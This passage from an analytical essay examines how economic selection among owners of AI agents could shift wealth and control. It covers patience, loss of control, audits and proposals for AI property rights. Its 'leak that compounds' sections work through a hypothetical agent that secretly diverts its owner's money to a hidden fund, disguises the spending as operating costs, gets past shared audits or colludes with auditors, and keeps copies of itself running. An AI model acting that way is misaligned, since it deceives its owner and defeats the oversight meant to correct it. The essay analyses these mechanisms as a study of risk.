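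Luck also matters more than the index suggests when there are very many competitors. Suppose 1,024 traders each have a different fixed belief about how ten coin tosses will turn out, together covering every possible sequence. One of them is bound to be right ten times in a row. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, uses this case to explain luck, then models a market in which the traders who know the true odds lose everything to a large group whose beliefs are all wrong. Members of that group expect high returns from their mistaken forecasts, and if their desire for extra spending also fades slowly as they get richer, they save more than the informed traders do. Within the group, the wealth goes to those whose beliefs happen to fit events, so an outsider who saw only the winners could easily mistake them for the best forecasters.

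Economic growth also changes the result. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, especially if their desire for more fades quickly as they get richer. Blume and Easley show that if the economy grows fast enough, a trader whose desire for more fades slowly can take over the market despite having a lower survival index. If AI agents bring rapid growth, selection would tend to favour owners of this kind.

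### What kind of owner gains

The owners who do best in these models are patient and have accurate beliefs. An owner who overrules an agent that forecasts better than they do is trading on worse beliefs, so a readiness to delegate should help as well. (This last step extends the theory, which has no AI agents in it.)

Delegating to a reckless agent doesn't help an owner survive, even if the agent's average return is high. Suppose an agent is equally likely to gain 60% or lose 50% in a year. Its average return is 5%, but a good year followed by a bad one turns $100 into $80, and an owner who leaves everything with this agent will almost certainly be ruined. Blume and Easley cite Leo Breiman's 1961 result that maximising the average logarithm of returns, which penalises large losses heavily, gives the best chance of long-run survival.

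None of these traits is cruel. A university endowment could have all of them, and so could a charity that plans to spend its money on vaccines in 2150. But in these models, kindness helps an owner only if it raises returns. If an agent can raise returns by breaking the law undetected, as in Hendrycks's example, its owner's wealth grows faster.

An owner can sometimes improve its chances of outlasting rivals by harming them, even at a loss to itself. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that Friedman's claim that competition favours profit-maximisers can fail when firms have market power, meaning they are large enough to affect their rivals' profits. Suppose a price cut costs a firm $1 million but costs its rival $3 million. The price cut leaves the firm poorer but more likely to outlast the rival. As fortunes become more concentrated, more owners will be large enough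 to do this.

### Copying the winner's strategy

If selection favours patience, people with other goals could be patient too. The strategy-stealing assumption, which Paul Christiano (2019) described, is that agents with good values can copy any competitor's winning strategy and so need not fall behind.

Suppose Tom spends so much because he gives half his returns to hospitals. Over 50 years, he gives away about $1.05 billion and has $1.15 billion left. If he copied Rosa's reinvestment rate, he would give away about $815 million and have $7.4 billion left, all of which could eventually go to hospitals. On these figures, copying Rosa is much better for hospitals overall, but worse for people who are ill now, since Tom's gifts in the first ten years would drop from $63 million to $15 million.

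Some of Tom's values are therefore harder to postpone than others. Christiano's simplest response is to count only what people want for the long term. People who care less about the long term will have less influence over it, but this loss happens once and doesn't grow. Readers of the post objected that people often don't know how to get what they want in the long run. An agent that defers to its owner may copy the owner's mistakes, and a competitor's agent may exploit them. Tom can't steal a strategy that neither he nor his agent can understand, or one that he would forbid his agent to use.

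Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well fail in important ways, and he worries most about competitors with what he calls locust-like values, who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Most competitors want resources for something else, so they eventually have to stop accumulating them and use them, whereas a locust never stops.

In the example of Rosa and Tom, a locust is an owner who reinvests all returns. A locust would take 252 years to become ten times as rich as Rosa with returns of 10%, and about 99 years with returns of 30%. Rosa could keep up by spending nothing. But if she did this forever, she would never get anything she wanted the money for, and once she started spending, she would fall behind again.

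Agreements don't solve this problem. Two countries in an arms race can both gain from a treaty because both would prefer smaller arsenals, but a locust likes the race itself, so a treaty would offer it nothing it wants. Carlsmith's example is a race to settle the galaxies, in which a locust would burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner.

He lists other reasons why good values might be a handicap. Some people refuse to lie or cheat, and some need to protect human beings, who are fragile. Values may also change as one system replaces another. An owner who carefully tests every new model before switching to it spends resources on testing each time, which an owner who doesn't care about the next model's values can avoid.

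Few people, if any, want money only to make it grow, so a locust is more likely to be an organisation than a person. A company that keeps all its earnings and tells its agents to expand could behave like one, even if every shareholder would be happy to stop at some point. Carlsmith also doubts that a world of locusts would necessarily be worthless, because locusts would have to be very intelligent to compete, and intelligent beings might be conscious. He still thinks such a world could plausibly be very bad, so he favours limiting the competition, but he warns that the power to limit it could be abused.

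### Whether competition produces cooperation

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful about competition. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, he asked whether competition among a great many AIs would really destroy everything people value. His first example was plankton. They are extremely diverse, even though they compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, where one might expect a single best kind to have replaced the rest.

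Part of the reason is that when one species spreads, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Millidge compares it to people banding together against a would-be ruler. A dominant owner might lose its advantage in a similar way if every rival trained its agents to exploit weaknesses in the dominant owner's agents.

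His main argument is that human kindness is a product of harsh competition. A group that works together can beat individuals who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection, loyalty and anger at cheats. AI agents might cooperate even better than humans. They could remember every past dealing and perhaps inspect one another's internal workings, which would make cheating very difficult.

Millidge says that cooperation of this kind needs certain conditions:

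- Many parties must have roughly equal power, so that groups can restrain individuals.
- They must have something to gain from trading with each other.
- They must deal with each other repeatedly and remember who cheated.
- They must be able to communicate, but not be able to calculate exactly when betrayal would pay.

He accepts that AI might undermine several of these. Large gaps in power could open up, agents with a single narrow goal might have little to trade, and a sufficiently intelligent agent could work out the best moment to defect instead of relying on a rule such as "never steal".

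Economic selection among owners threatens the first condition. After 100 years, Rosa is 42 times as rich as Tom and has little reason left to treat him as an equal. Tom might have allies, though, and Millidge stresses the difference between being more powerful than any other person and being more powerful than everyone else combined. Rosa would need 123 years to match the combined wealth of a hundred people like Tom with returns of 10%, but only 46 years with returns of 30%. Higher returns would therefore give a coalition less time to hold her back.

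In comments on the transcript, readers also objected that the cooperation Millidge describes arose among humans of similar power, and one noted that humanity's treatment of other species is not encouraging. Millidge replied that competition can produce goodness and sometimes has, but that he would not claim it always does. He added that the resulting cooperation need not include humans. Applied to owners, this means the richest might deal fairly with one another and leave everyone else out.

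### Heirs, taxes and changes of mind

These calculations all assume that owners stay the same for a long time. But owners die and divide their money among children, who may spend it rather than invest it. Governments tax owners, courts break up their companies, and some owners give everything away late in life.

Several of these have less effect than one might expect. When a court breaks up a company, the shareholders usually receive shares in the pieces, so the owners are as rich as before. If Rosa and Tom both paid a flat 30% tax on returns, she would still build a tenfold lead over him, in 86 years instead of 62. Higher tax rates on larger fortunes could do more, if governments managed to collect the taxes.

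Dividing a fortune among heirs also has a limited effect. Over 30 years, Rosa's fortune grows 13-fold, so if she leaves it to two children, each inherits more than six times what she started with. Tom's grows about fourfold, so even an only child who inherits all of it is poorer than either of Rosa's children.

Children who don't take after their parents are a more serious problem for the argument. The Norwegian tax records suggest that families pass on only part of what makes fortunes grow. In the worst case for economic selection, they pass on none of it. Suppose everyone inherits the same amount, and chance determines which half of heirs reinvest like Rosa and which half like Tom. With returns of 10%, the patient half owns 75% of all wealth after 30 years. In the next generation, chance again determines who is patient, and the patient share falls back to 50%. No family stays the richest,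 but patient heirs still own most of the wealth for much of the time.

With returns of 30%, the patient half would own 95% of all wealth before the shuffle. The strongest reply to the objection is that inheritance and changes of mind happen at the pace of human lives, so if agents make fortunes grow several times faster, much more selection happens between one inheritance and the next. This reply depends on returns rising that much and staying high, which nobody can be sure of.

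Wealth might also pass more regularly from parents to children. In *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview published by the research organisation Forethought, Trammell argues that family dynasties would become far more important after automation. One likely reason is that people could no longer get rich by working, so their wealth would depend much more on what they inherited.

Owners can also arrange for reinvestment to continue whatever their heirs are like. Rosa could put her fortune into a trust or a company and tell its agents to keep reinvesting 90% after her death. Her grandchildren could then spend the other 10% as extravagantly as they liked. But the plan relies on the agents still following her instructions decades later, when she can no longer check.

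## The view that owners lose control of what they own

Some writers think owners will lose control of their agents within their own lifetimes. Humans would still legally own every company and every AI agent, but the agents would make the decisions, and the owners would be unable to judge them.

### From landlords to shareholders

Millidge made this argument in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), before the keynote in which he was more hopeful about competition. The essay compares people who live off AI labour to the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the capital, which was mainly farmland. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor figures, even in countries that industrialised peacefully. This happened although factories and railways needed enormous investment, so people who already had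 capital seemed certain to gain from them.

Millidge's explanation is partly that landowners couldn't tell what the new businesses were worth. A landlord knew what a field would yield and could charge a rent that took nearly all the surplus. He knew far less about steel mills, so the mill owner kept much of the gain. Millidge expects human investors to understand AI businesses just as badly and to miss some of the gains. If existing owners let 1% of the wealth go to newcomers in each round of growth, their share falls to half after 69 rounds, and faster growth makes the rounds shorter.

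But the industrialists were people, and the law let them own mills. When AI agents are property, whatever one owner fails to capture goes to another owner, unless agents find a way to keep it for themselves. This part of the history therefore fits better with the view that selection moves to the owners. A LessWrong reader of the essay also objected that the aristocracy was never a single class with a common interest, and the same is true of people who own AI agents.

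Millidge's last reason would apply even if agents owned nothing. Shareholders already have little control over the companies they own, and ownership mostly protects them from the worst abuses. Someone with small stakes in hundreds of companies has no reason to study any one of them closely, while the managers work on one company full time and know how it runs. Millidge thinks this gap would widen if AI agents ran companies, because they would be faster and better informed than their owners. Humans could then lose practical control long before they lost their shares.

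In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect, as Hendrycks does, that companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose ground to companies that don't. They also doubt that people could oversee the work effectively, because there would be too much of it and it would move too fast. People could lose control without any AI system planning a takeover, since each company has its own reasons to hand over decisions.

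Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions. An owner might not notice this, because the dividends keep rising. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford basic necessities because AI operations use the land and energy. Owners would be better protected from this than people who own nothing, as long as their dividends kept pace with prices.

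Owners who lost control of a company would normally go to court, and their legal title protects them only if the courts enforce it. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken people's influence over the state as well. A government funded by AI profits depends less on its citizens, as oil-rich governments already do, and politicians might rely on AI systems to tell them what the law is.

This is a long chain of predictions, and the paper describes mechanisms without measuring how strong they are. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. The narrower claim about owners assumes only that an agent becomes good enough for its owner to stop checking it.

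### How owners lose control in economic theory

Jensen and Meckling (1976) begin *Theory of the Firm* with Adam Smith's remark that company directors can't be expected to guard other people's money as anxiously as partners guard their own. They define agency costs as the sum of what the owner spends on monitoring the agent (here, a manager), what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behaviour (bonding), and the loss that remains because the agent still doesn't do exactly what the owner would want. Monitoring includes budgets and operating rules as well as inspections.

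An owned AI agent can't put up money as a guarantee, though its developer could. Otherwise the definition fits AI agents well, and it explains why a sensible owner might knowingly accept an agent that doesn't always act in the owner's interest. Jensen and Meckling compare agency costs to the cost of iron ore. Everybody would prefer ore to be free, but using it isn't wasteful just because it has a price.

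*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how control can change hands without the rules changing. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. Suppose Omar has an agent that proposes investments. Omar's best option would earn him $10 million, and the agent's preferred option would earn him $6 million on average. Omar has time to study one decision in five, while the agent works out the options nine times in ten.

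When Omar has studied a decision, he picks the best option. When he hasn't, he approves whatever the agent proposes, because $6 million is better than nothing and a blind guess could lose money. The agent therefore gets its way 72% of the time, and Omar earns an average of $6.3 million per decision. Suppose the agent finds ten times as many investments but Omar has no more time, so he studies only one in 50. The agent then gets its way 88% of the time. Omar earns less per decision, about $5.5 million, but with ten times as many decisions he is much richer, and he still has formal authority over all of them.

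Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including urgent decisions and owners who must agree with each other before they can intervene. A subordinate whose aims differ from the boss's may also withhold information, because a well-informed boss is more likely to overrule them. But the theory limits how much control owners lose. Omar approves proposals unread only because he expects to gain from them, and he would refuse them if he expected to lose money. An agent with bad aims gets real authority only if it can hide those aims.

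One of their results may not carry over to AI agents. Frequent interference discourages human subordinates from looking for good projects, which gives bosses a reason to hold back. An AI agent might search just as hard however often Omar overrules it, and in that case the main limit on how often he intervenes would be his time.

How much ownership is worth to an owner who knows so little depends on what the owner could do instead. Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* developed the theory of ownership as residual control. Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017) illustrates this with a power plant built next to a coal mine. Ten years into their contract, it turns out that high-ash coal is bad for the plant but cheap for the mine, and the contract doesn't mention ash. The mine can charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal because the plant has no good alternative.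 If the plant had bought the mine, it could order the switch.

However, Hart points out that buying the mine would achieve little if its manager were indispensable, because the manager could then demand a huge raise for making the same switch. An agent would be indispensable in this sense if it earned far more than any replacement. It couldn't collect a salary, but its owner might have to tolerate its behavior.

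Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership as the power to exclude people from an asset, and show how this power influences the people who work with it. In their example, a chef on a yacht can learn a cuisine that a rich customer loves. Learning it costs the chef 100 and is worth 240 to the customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, all three must agree on how to split the 240, so the chef expects 80 and doesn't learn it. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef expects 120 and learns it. By the same logic, an owner who can shut an AI agent out of bank accounts and servers has some influence over it, provided the agent wants access.

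Hart and Moore also note that one party can hold the right to control an asset while another holds the right to its profits, so an owner who has stopped making decisions might still receive every dividend.

### Platforms as a third party

AI agents often work inside accounts on websites that belong to somebody else, and the older theories leave out these website owners. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether a person may let an agent operate their account. They mention two disputes, one between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over shopping, and one between the Chinese messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao. Although the agent does only what the user could do by hand, the platform may want to keep it out.

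Zhang and Xu treat this as a question of residual control. If platforms can ban agents whenever they like, users and developers will invest less in agents, for fear that a platform will lock them out or demand a large cut. If users have an absolute right to use agents, developers won't bear all the costs of harm to other people, such as someone whose private messages an agent reads. Zhang and Xu favour protecting an agent if users can withdraw permission, auditors can check what it did, and it stays within what the user authorised. Platforms could refuse any other agent. The paper's simulations illustrate the model but don't estimate effects in any real dispute.

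This means that owners can share control of their agents with companies they don't own. A platform that bans an agent limits what its owner can do, but also what the agent can do without the owner's knowledge.

### A leak that compounds

Suppose Mei and Omar each start with $100 million and spend nothing. Mei still approves every trade and earns 8% a year, while Omar leaves everything to his agent. The agent earns 14% a year, but each year it diverts assets worth 2% of Omar's fortune to a hidden fund, so his fortune grows by 12%. The hidden fund also earns 14%.

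| Years | Mei | Omar | Hidden fund | Fund's share of Omar's fortune and the fund combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $0 | 0% |
| 10 | $216 million | $311 million | $60 million | 16% |
| 20 | $466 million | $965 million | $410 million | 30% |
| 39 | $2.0 billion | $8.3 billion | $8.3 billion | 50% |
| 60 | $10 billion | $90 billion | $170 billion | 65% |

Omar's fortune and the hidden fund together grow by 14% a year, because all of the money earns 14%, but Omar's part grows by only 12%. After t years he therefore has (1.12/1.14)^t of the total, and the fund has 1 − (1.12/1.14)^t.

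Omar does better than Mei throughout, so anyone comparing the two would advise Mei to delegate. But after 22 years, the fund is bigger than Mei's fortune.

The effect on economic selection depends on where the 2% goes. If the agent wastes it, perhaps on servers it doesn't need, there is no fund. Selection then acts only on owners, and it favours Omar despite his careless agent. If the agent quietly steers the money to the company that developed it, the table still applies, but the last two columns describe another human-owned fortune. Selection would then favour owners who supply agents over owners who use them. A share of wealth grows under an agent's direction only if the agent keeps the money and reinvests it.

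This change wouldn't affect who legally owns the money. The agent can't own the fund, and under Fagan's view of accession Omar would own it and everything it earned, whether or not he knew it existed. Legally, his fortune has grown by 14% a year. The agent could keep the fund in a digital wallet or a shell company, but the money wouldn't have to leave Omar's books. The agent could instead spend the 2% on running more copies of itself and record this as an operating cost. Hart gives a similar example of a mine manager who reinvests profits instead of paying dividends to the investor.

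### When selection would act on the agents

The table makes the strong assumption that nobody notices the fund for decades. If Omar had even a 10% chance of finding it each year, the fund would have a 12% chance of going unnoticed by him for 20 years and less than a 2% chance for 39.

Widespread use of the same agent makes secrecy harder still. If 1,000 owners use it and each has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fund each year, about 100 would discover one in the first year and presumably warn the rest. A diversion scheme could last only if it were almost impossible to detect, which could happen if all the owners relied on the same kind of audit and the agent had learned to get past it.

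The fund must also grow quickly, and hiding money probably makes it harder to invest. If the fund earned only 8%, its share would reach about 20% after 20 years but never exceed a third. The agent's share keeps rising towards 100% only if the hidden money grows at least as fast as the owner's fortune does after the diversion. If the agent spent the fund on something else, it would soon stop mattering.

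Finally, the habit of diverting has to pass to later agents. Omar is unlikely to keep the same agent for 39 years, and an honest successor might find the fund and report it. If Omar changed agents every five years and each new one had an even chance of continuing the scheme, it would have a one in sixteen chance of lasting through four changes. The scheme would be more likely to last if developers trained each new model from the previous one, or if the old agent used the fund to keep a copy of itself running elsewhere.

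If all of this were true, Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection could hold among agents too, even though no agent legally owned anything. Some agents would divert more funds than others, those funds would pay for more copies of them, and the copies would behave the same way.

Millidge's remedy would block most of this. He wants to prevent populations of AI agents that can copy themselves, make transactions and support themselves financially. He sees little direct economic reason to build such agents, since companies would rather have agents that follow instructions, but he worries that competition will slowly push companies to give agents more autonomy. Rules requiring that people can audit and control AI systems would help prevent that. He still expects some agents to escape human control eventually.

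### Audits and rival agents

Large companies have had similar problems with human managers for centuries, and many have survived. Fama and Jensen, in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, attribute this partly to the benefits of specialisation and partly to the common practice of having some people propose and carry out decisions and others approve and monitor them. Owners could do the same with AI agents by having one agent propose trades, another approve them and a third check the accounts.

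This is a good reply to the worry that AI work is too fast and complicated for people to oversee. Omar can't read a million trades, but an auditing agent can. The auditor might, however, share the faults of the agent it audits. If two auditors each miss half of all diversions for unrelated reasons, only a quarter will get past both. If they are copies of the same model, the second may miss everything the first missed. Two agents could also cooperate against their owner.

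Auditing also costs money, so Jensen and Meckling's theory predicts that owners will stop adding audits before they eliminate all diversion. Suppose one audit costs 0.5% of assets a year and halves the diversion to 1%. Omar's growth rate then rises from 12% to 12.5%. If a second audit also cost 0.5% but only cut the diversion to 0.7%, his growth rate would fall to 12.3%, so he would stop after the first. With one audit, the hidden fund would reach 17% of the combined total after 20 years instead of 30%.

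Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much AI agents spend without supervision across the whole economy, and what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems mostly make. A company's accounts might show nothing wrong while these figures rose quickly.

### The cost of switching an agent off

Omar can always switch off an agent that he catches. This resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which a subordinate can start projects without approval and the boss can stop them later. The boss stops a project only when the loss from letting it continue is larger than the cost of stopping it.

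How much diversion Omar should accept depends on his alternatives. If his only other option is to trade as Mei does and earn 8%, he is better off keeping his agent as long as it diverts less than 6% a year, even if he knows about every dollar. At 5%, his fortune would still grow faster than Mei's, but the fund would be larger than his fortune after 16 years. If he could hire another agent that earned 14% and diverted only 1%, he would have no reason to keep the first one. Jensen and Meckling make the same point about managers, who have more freedom to depart from the owner's wishes when they cost more to replace.

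AI agents could be much easier to replace than managers, since developers can copy a good one quickly. But replacing an agent helps only if the available agents differ. If they all came from a few similar models, Omar might switch suppliers and still have the same problem.

Many supposed owners only rent their agents. Hart and Moore note that somebody who buys a service from another firm can stop dealing with the firm but can't choose which of its workers to fire. A customer who finds a dishonest agent can likewise cancel the subscription, but only the developer can retire the model, and other customers may keep using it.

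### Whether competition punishes slack

Suppose a third owner, Lena, has an agent that earns 14% and diverts nothing. After 20 years she is 42% richer than Omar. Selection among owners would favour those with faithful agents, which seems good for human control.

This reply has two problems. First, Jensen and Meckling observe that competition won't eliminate a firm with agency costs if its rivals' costs are just as high. If nobody can build an agent like Lena's, competition only helps Omar outgrow Mei. Second, even when faithful agents exist, the penalty for caution is larger than the penalty for agency costs. Omar needs 63 years to become ten times as rich as Mei, but Lena needs 130 years to become ten times as rich as Omar.

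The other problem is that Lena's success reduces Omar's share but not the hidden fund's. Omar's fortune and the fund together grow exactly as fast as Lena's fortune, so his agent has gained the money that Omar has lost relative to Lena. Competition would reduce the agent's share only if owners like Omar noticed the difference and switched to agents like Lena's.

Owners might not notice for a long time. Suppose everyone knows that a faithful agent earns 14% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 15%. A shortfall of 2 points a year would take about 225 years to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out bad luck. If Omar could compare his agent with one that made nearly the same trades, so that the difference between their returns had a standard deviation of only 4%, he would need about 16 years. By then, the fund would already hold about a quarter of the money.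 An auditor who traced where the money went could find the problem much sooner than an owner who only compared results.

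## The view that agents should hold property themselves

Omar's agent had to hide its fund because it could not legally own one. Some writers would let agents keep money openly. The most detailed proposal comes from Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. Guive Assadi and Matthew Barnett want similar rights for partly different reasons. All four accept AI agents building up wealth of their own, which Hoel and Aguirre want to prevent. Each agent's share of total wealth could then rise or fall under selection, as a human owner's does.

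### Trade in place of control

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that treating capable agents as property is dangerous, because owners gain by replacing any agent whose goals differ from theirs, and such an agent gains by attacking first. If agents could own property, make contracts and sue, both sides could do better by trading. In their simple model, a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 and each trade is worth 3, so 1,667 trades are worth more than an attack.

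Salib and Goldstein worry about owners replacing their agents, the process Boudry and Friederich call domestication. They imagine an owner whose agent shares 40% of the owner's goals when a replacement would share 80%, and say the owner will naturally switch. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, Salib added that companies already switch off or retrain models that don't do what they want. Salib and Goldstein therefore agree with Boudry and Friederich that owners select the agents that suit them, but disagree about how a capable agent would respond once it understood this.

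Trading would let agents grow rich in small steps. In one of the paper's examples, an agent invents a vaccine and receives computing power to use as it likes. Both sides gain, but the agent can use the computing power to earn more money, whereas people use the vaccine to stay healthy. If the agent earned $1 million, spent it on chips that return 10% a year, and reinvested everything, it would have about $17 million after 30 years. Unless its customers also invest, every fair trade of this kind moves a little more of the world's capital to agents.

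The trades also need humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could keep its value even if agents did every job better, as long as computing power is the limit on how much agents can do. An agent might pay a person to maintain its servers rather than spend valuable computing time on the job. If energy is the limit instead, the argument fails, because people need energy to live and the agent would use less of it by doing the job itself. Humans who still earned wages could save some of them, which would slow the shift of wealth to agents, but humans without work would have only what they already owned.

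Salib and Goldstein think agents should have no general right to privacy, to improve themselves or to reproduce. Copying an AI is so easy that unsupervised agents could soon vastly outnumber humans. Under these limits, humans could still decide which agents exist, but an agent that may not copy itself could buy shares, lend money and pay other agents to work for it.

### Why owned agents might produce less

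In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Goldstein and Salib describe owned agents as unfree labour and expect them to hold back growth. They argue that an agent with its own goals has little reason to work hard or invent anything if its owner takes everything it produces. Its owner may also keep it from its most valuable work. OpenAI, for example, would be unlikely to lend its best models to a competitor's research team. And the law can't fine an agent that owns nothing or hold it to a contract.

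Goldstein and Salib's evidence comes from human history. They cite Markevich and Zhuravskaya, who found that abolishing serfdom in Russia raised industrial output by between 39% and 86% and total output by nearly 18%. But developers can change an agent's interests by retraining it, which lords could not do to serfs. An agent that cared only about its owner's profits would work just as hard unpaid, so the argument about effort applies only to agents that want something for themselves. Goldstein and Salib expect such agents to be normal because nobody knows how to align AI reliably. The argument about misplaced work applies even to a perfectly loyal agent.

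Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that unfree labour was often immensely profitable for the people who controlled it, and that this helped such systems last. If the same is true of AI agents, competition among owners will preserve ownership even if everyone else would be better off without it.

Owners would voluntarily share earnings with their agents only if doing so raised their own returns. Suppose Ines has $100 million and an agent that earns 10% a year with little effort. She offers it a fifth of its earnings, and its return rises to 14%. After the agent's share, Ines earns 11.2%, so after 20 years she has $836 million instead of $673 million. If the agent saves its whole share and also earns 14% on its savings, it has $539 million. Any return above 12.5% would have made the offer worthwhile for Ines.

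Current law makes this bargain hard to strike. As Salib and Goldstein point out, an owner can promise an agent part of the proceeds and then not pay, so the agent has little reason to believe the promise. Contract rights for agents would let Ines bind herself to her promise. If paid agents worked that much better, owners who made such deals would grow faster than owners who didn't, and selection among owners would itself move wealth to agents.

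Goldstein and Salib accept that giving agents rights would leave humans with a smaller share of the economy, but argue that faster growth would more than make up for it. If agents came to consume half of all resources, humans would still gain once the economy was more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. With growth of 6% a year instead of 5%, this would take 73 years. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the agents' share stays at half, because agents that saved would own a larger share every year. Ines gains in the long run because her fortune grows faster than before, but after 20 years she holds only 61% of the money she and her agent have together, and her share keeps falling. Goldstein and Salib would address this by taxing large fortunes, whether humans or agents hold them.

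### Agents that want to repay

Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that such rights would reward companies for making agents with good values. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers.

Suppose a company spends $20 million training an agent that then earns $10 million a year for five years. If the company owns the agent, it collects the full $50 million whatever the agent wants. If the agent can demand wages, the company gets only what the agent chooses to give it. The company needs at least 40% of the earnings to break even, so it has to train an agent that wants to repay it. A company that couldn't do this would lose money on every agent and would presumably stop making them.

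In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), podcast host Daniel Filan objected that a company that can train an agent to give away its wages can probably train it to do whatever else the company wants, in which case property rights add little to safety. Assadi agreed that the proposal would be pointless if such training were certain to work forever. He sees the rights partly as insurance, amounting to a pause on AI development that begins only if alignment turns out to be hard. He expects the first agents to be easy to align but thinks later agents will drift away from the first ones through a kind of cultural evolution, in which some agents spread more than others.

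After that, Assadi would rely on shared property law to keep humans safe. Agents that own things would hesitate to rob humans, because any agent that expects to become obsolete would fear being robbed next. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, this one works even if human labour is worthless.

Secure property rights would protect humans from theft, but agents' wealth could still grow faster than theirs. In Assadi's future, people might live off land and shares while agents do all the work. A family that spends half its returns would keep everything it owned and still fall behind an agent that spends nothing, as Tom fell behind Rosa.

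### Whether repayment survives competition

Assadi's argument is about which agents companies choose to make. Once agents own property, it also matters which of them grow richest. Suppose two agents each have $100 million and earn 10% a year. One gives half its earnings to its maker, which also invests them at 10%, while the other keeps all of its earnings.

| Years | Repaying agent | Its maker | Keeping agent |
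|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| 25 | $339 million | $745 million | $1.1 billion |
| 50 | $1.1 billion | $10.6 billion | $11.7 billion |

The repaying agent's wealth grows by 5% a year and the keeping agent's by 10%, so after about 50 years the keeping agent has ten times as much. The maker and its repaying agent together have as much as the keeping agent. But between the two agents, most of the wealth goes to the one that has no wish to repay anyone.

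Companies could try to prevent this by making only agents that repay. Suppose they succeed 99 times out of 100, and all 100 agents start with the same amount. With returns of 10%, the one agent that doesn't repay would be as rich as the other 99 combined after 99 years. With returns of 30%, it would take 37 years. That agent could then pay for new agents, and it would have no reason to want them trained to send money to a human company. Rights therefore reward repayment only while human makers decide which agents to copy. Salib and Goldstein would not let agents reproduce, which would help makers keep control of that decision, although a rich agent might find a company willing to build new agents for it.

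The best reply is that repaying agents would attract more investment. Few people would fund an agent that gave nothing back, while one with a good record could raise new money every year. The repaying agent hands over 5% of its assets a year, so it would match the keeping agent's growth if it raised 5% and grow faster if it raised 8%. But its maker would have to reinvest the whole payment just to keep the two agents level, and anything beyond that would have to come from other savers.

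Investors can also rely on contracts instead of goodwill. An agent with contract rights could borrow $100 million at 6%, invest it at 10% and keep the difference, and a court would make it pay its lenders. With the returns on its own $100 million, this would raise the agent's growth to 14% in the first year, even though it still gave its maker nothing. Lenders would favour agents that pay their debts, a useful trait but a narrower one than Assadi wants to encourage.

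The cost of training is different, because an agent can't take out a loan before it exists. Assadi suggests a compromise that would cover this cost by giving the maker a stake of less than 100% in each new agent. But this would weaken his mechanism, because a company with a legal right to, say, 40% of an agent's earnings would collect that share even if the agent were disloyal.

### Accepting a smaller human share

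In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Matthew Barnett distinguishes violent disempowerment, in which AIs kill or rob humans, from peaceful disempowerment, in which humans lose most of their relative wealth and influence without being attacked. He thinks peaceful disempowerment could be a good outcome, and he doesn't treat a growing AI share as a problem to solve. He borrows Millidge's comparison with the landed aristocracy but draws a more optimistic lesson from it. Many aristocrats kept getting richer even as their class lost its dominance, because most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense.

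The moral argument compares AIs to children. Parents let a child grow up, gain legal freedoms and perhaps become powerful. If an AI has an equally sophisticated mind, Barnett sees no good reason to refuse it the same freedoms merely because it isn't biological. He would still grant these freedoms gradually and restrict agents that behave dangerously.

Barnett expects advanced AIs to have rich and varied goals, perhaps more so than humans. Economic selection gives some reason to doubt this. An agent that spent its earnings on writing music or protecting forests would lose share of total wealth to one that reinvested them. The wealthiest agents could end up closer to Carlsmith's locusts than to the minds Barnett describes, even if the first generation was as varied as he hopes.

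A commenter on the post asked where free agents would get any money. Humans start with all the wealth, and if anyone can copy an agent cheaply, competition will push its wages down to the cost of running it. An agent that earns $20 a month and has computing costs of $15 can save $60 a year. If copies keep entering the market until the wage falls to $15, it saves nothing, and a right to own property makes no difference to its share of wealth. Chip owners would collect the gains instead.

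Barnett replied that wages might stay higher, at least at first, because capital is plentiful today compared with labour. He added that regulations making new AIs costly to create could keep their wages up indefinitely. This is a problem for Salib and Goldstein's plan, because a limit on copying would stop agents from multiplying but would also keep their labour scarce, giving each agent more to save.

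### Companies that humans own and AIs run

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, suggest something between ownership and full rights. They argue that the law can't punish or reward an agent unless it can tell which agent acted. That can be difficult, since a single request to a home assistant might set off dozens of short-lived copies from several developers. They therefore propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own but AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits, and a public register names its human owners.

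The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key, and an action legally counts as the company's only if it carries a valid digital signature. The manager can hand out narrower permissions, so one copy might be able to read the accounts but not spend, while another could make purchases up to $100.

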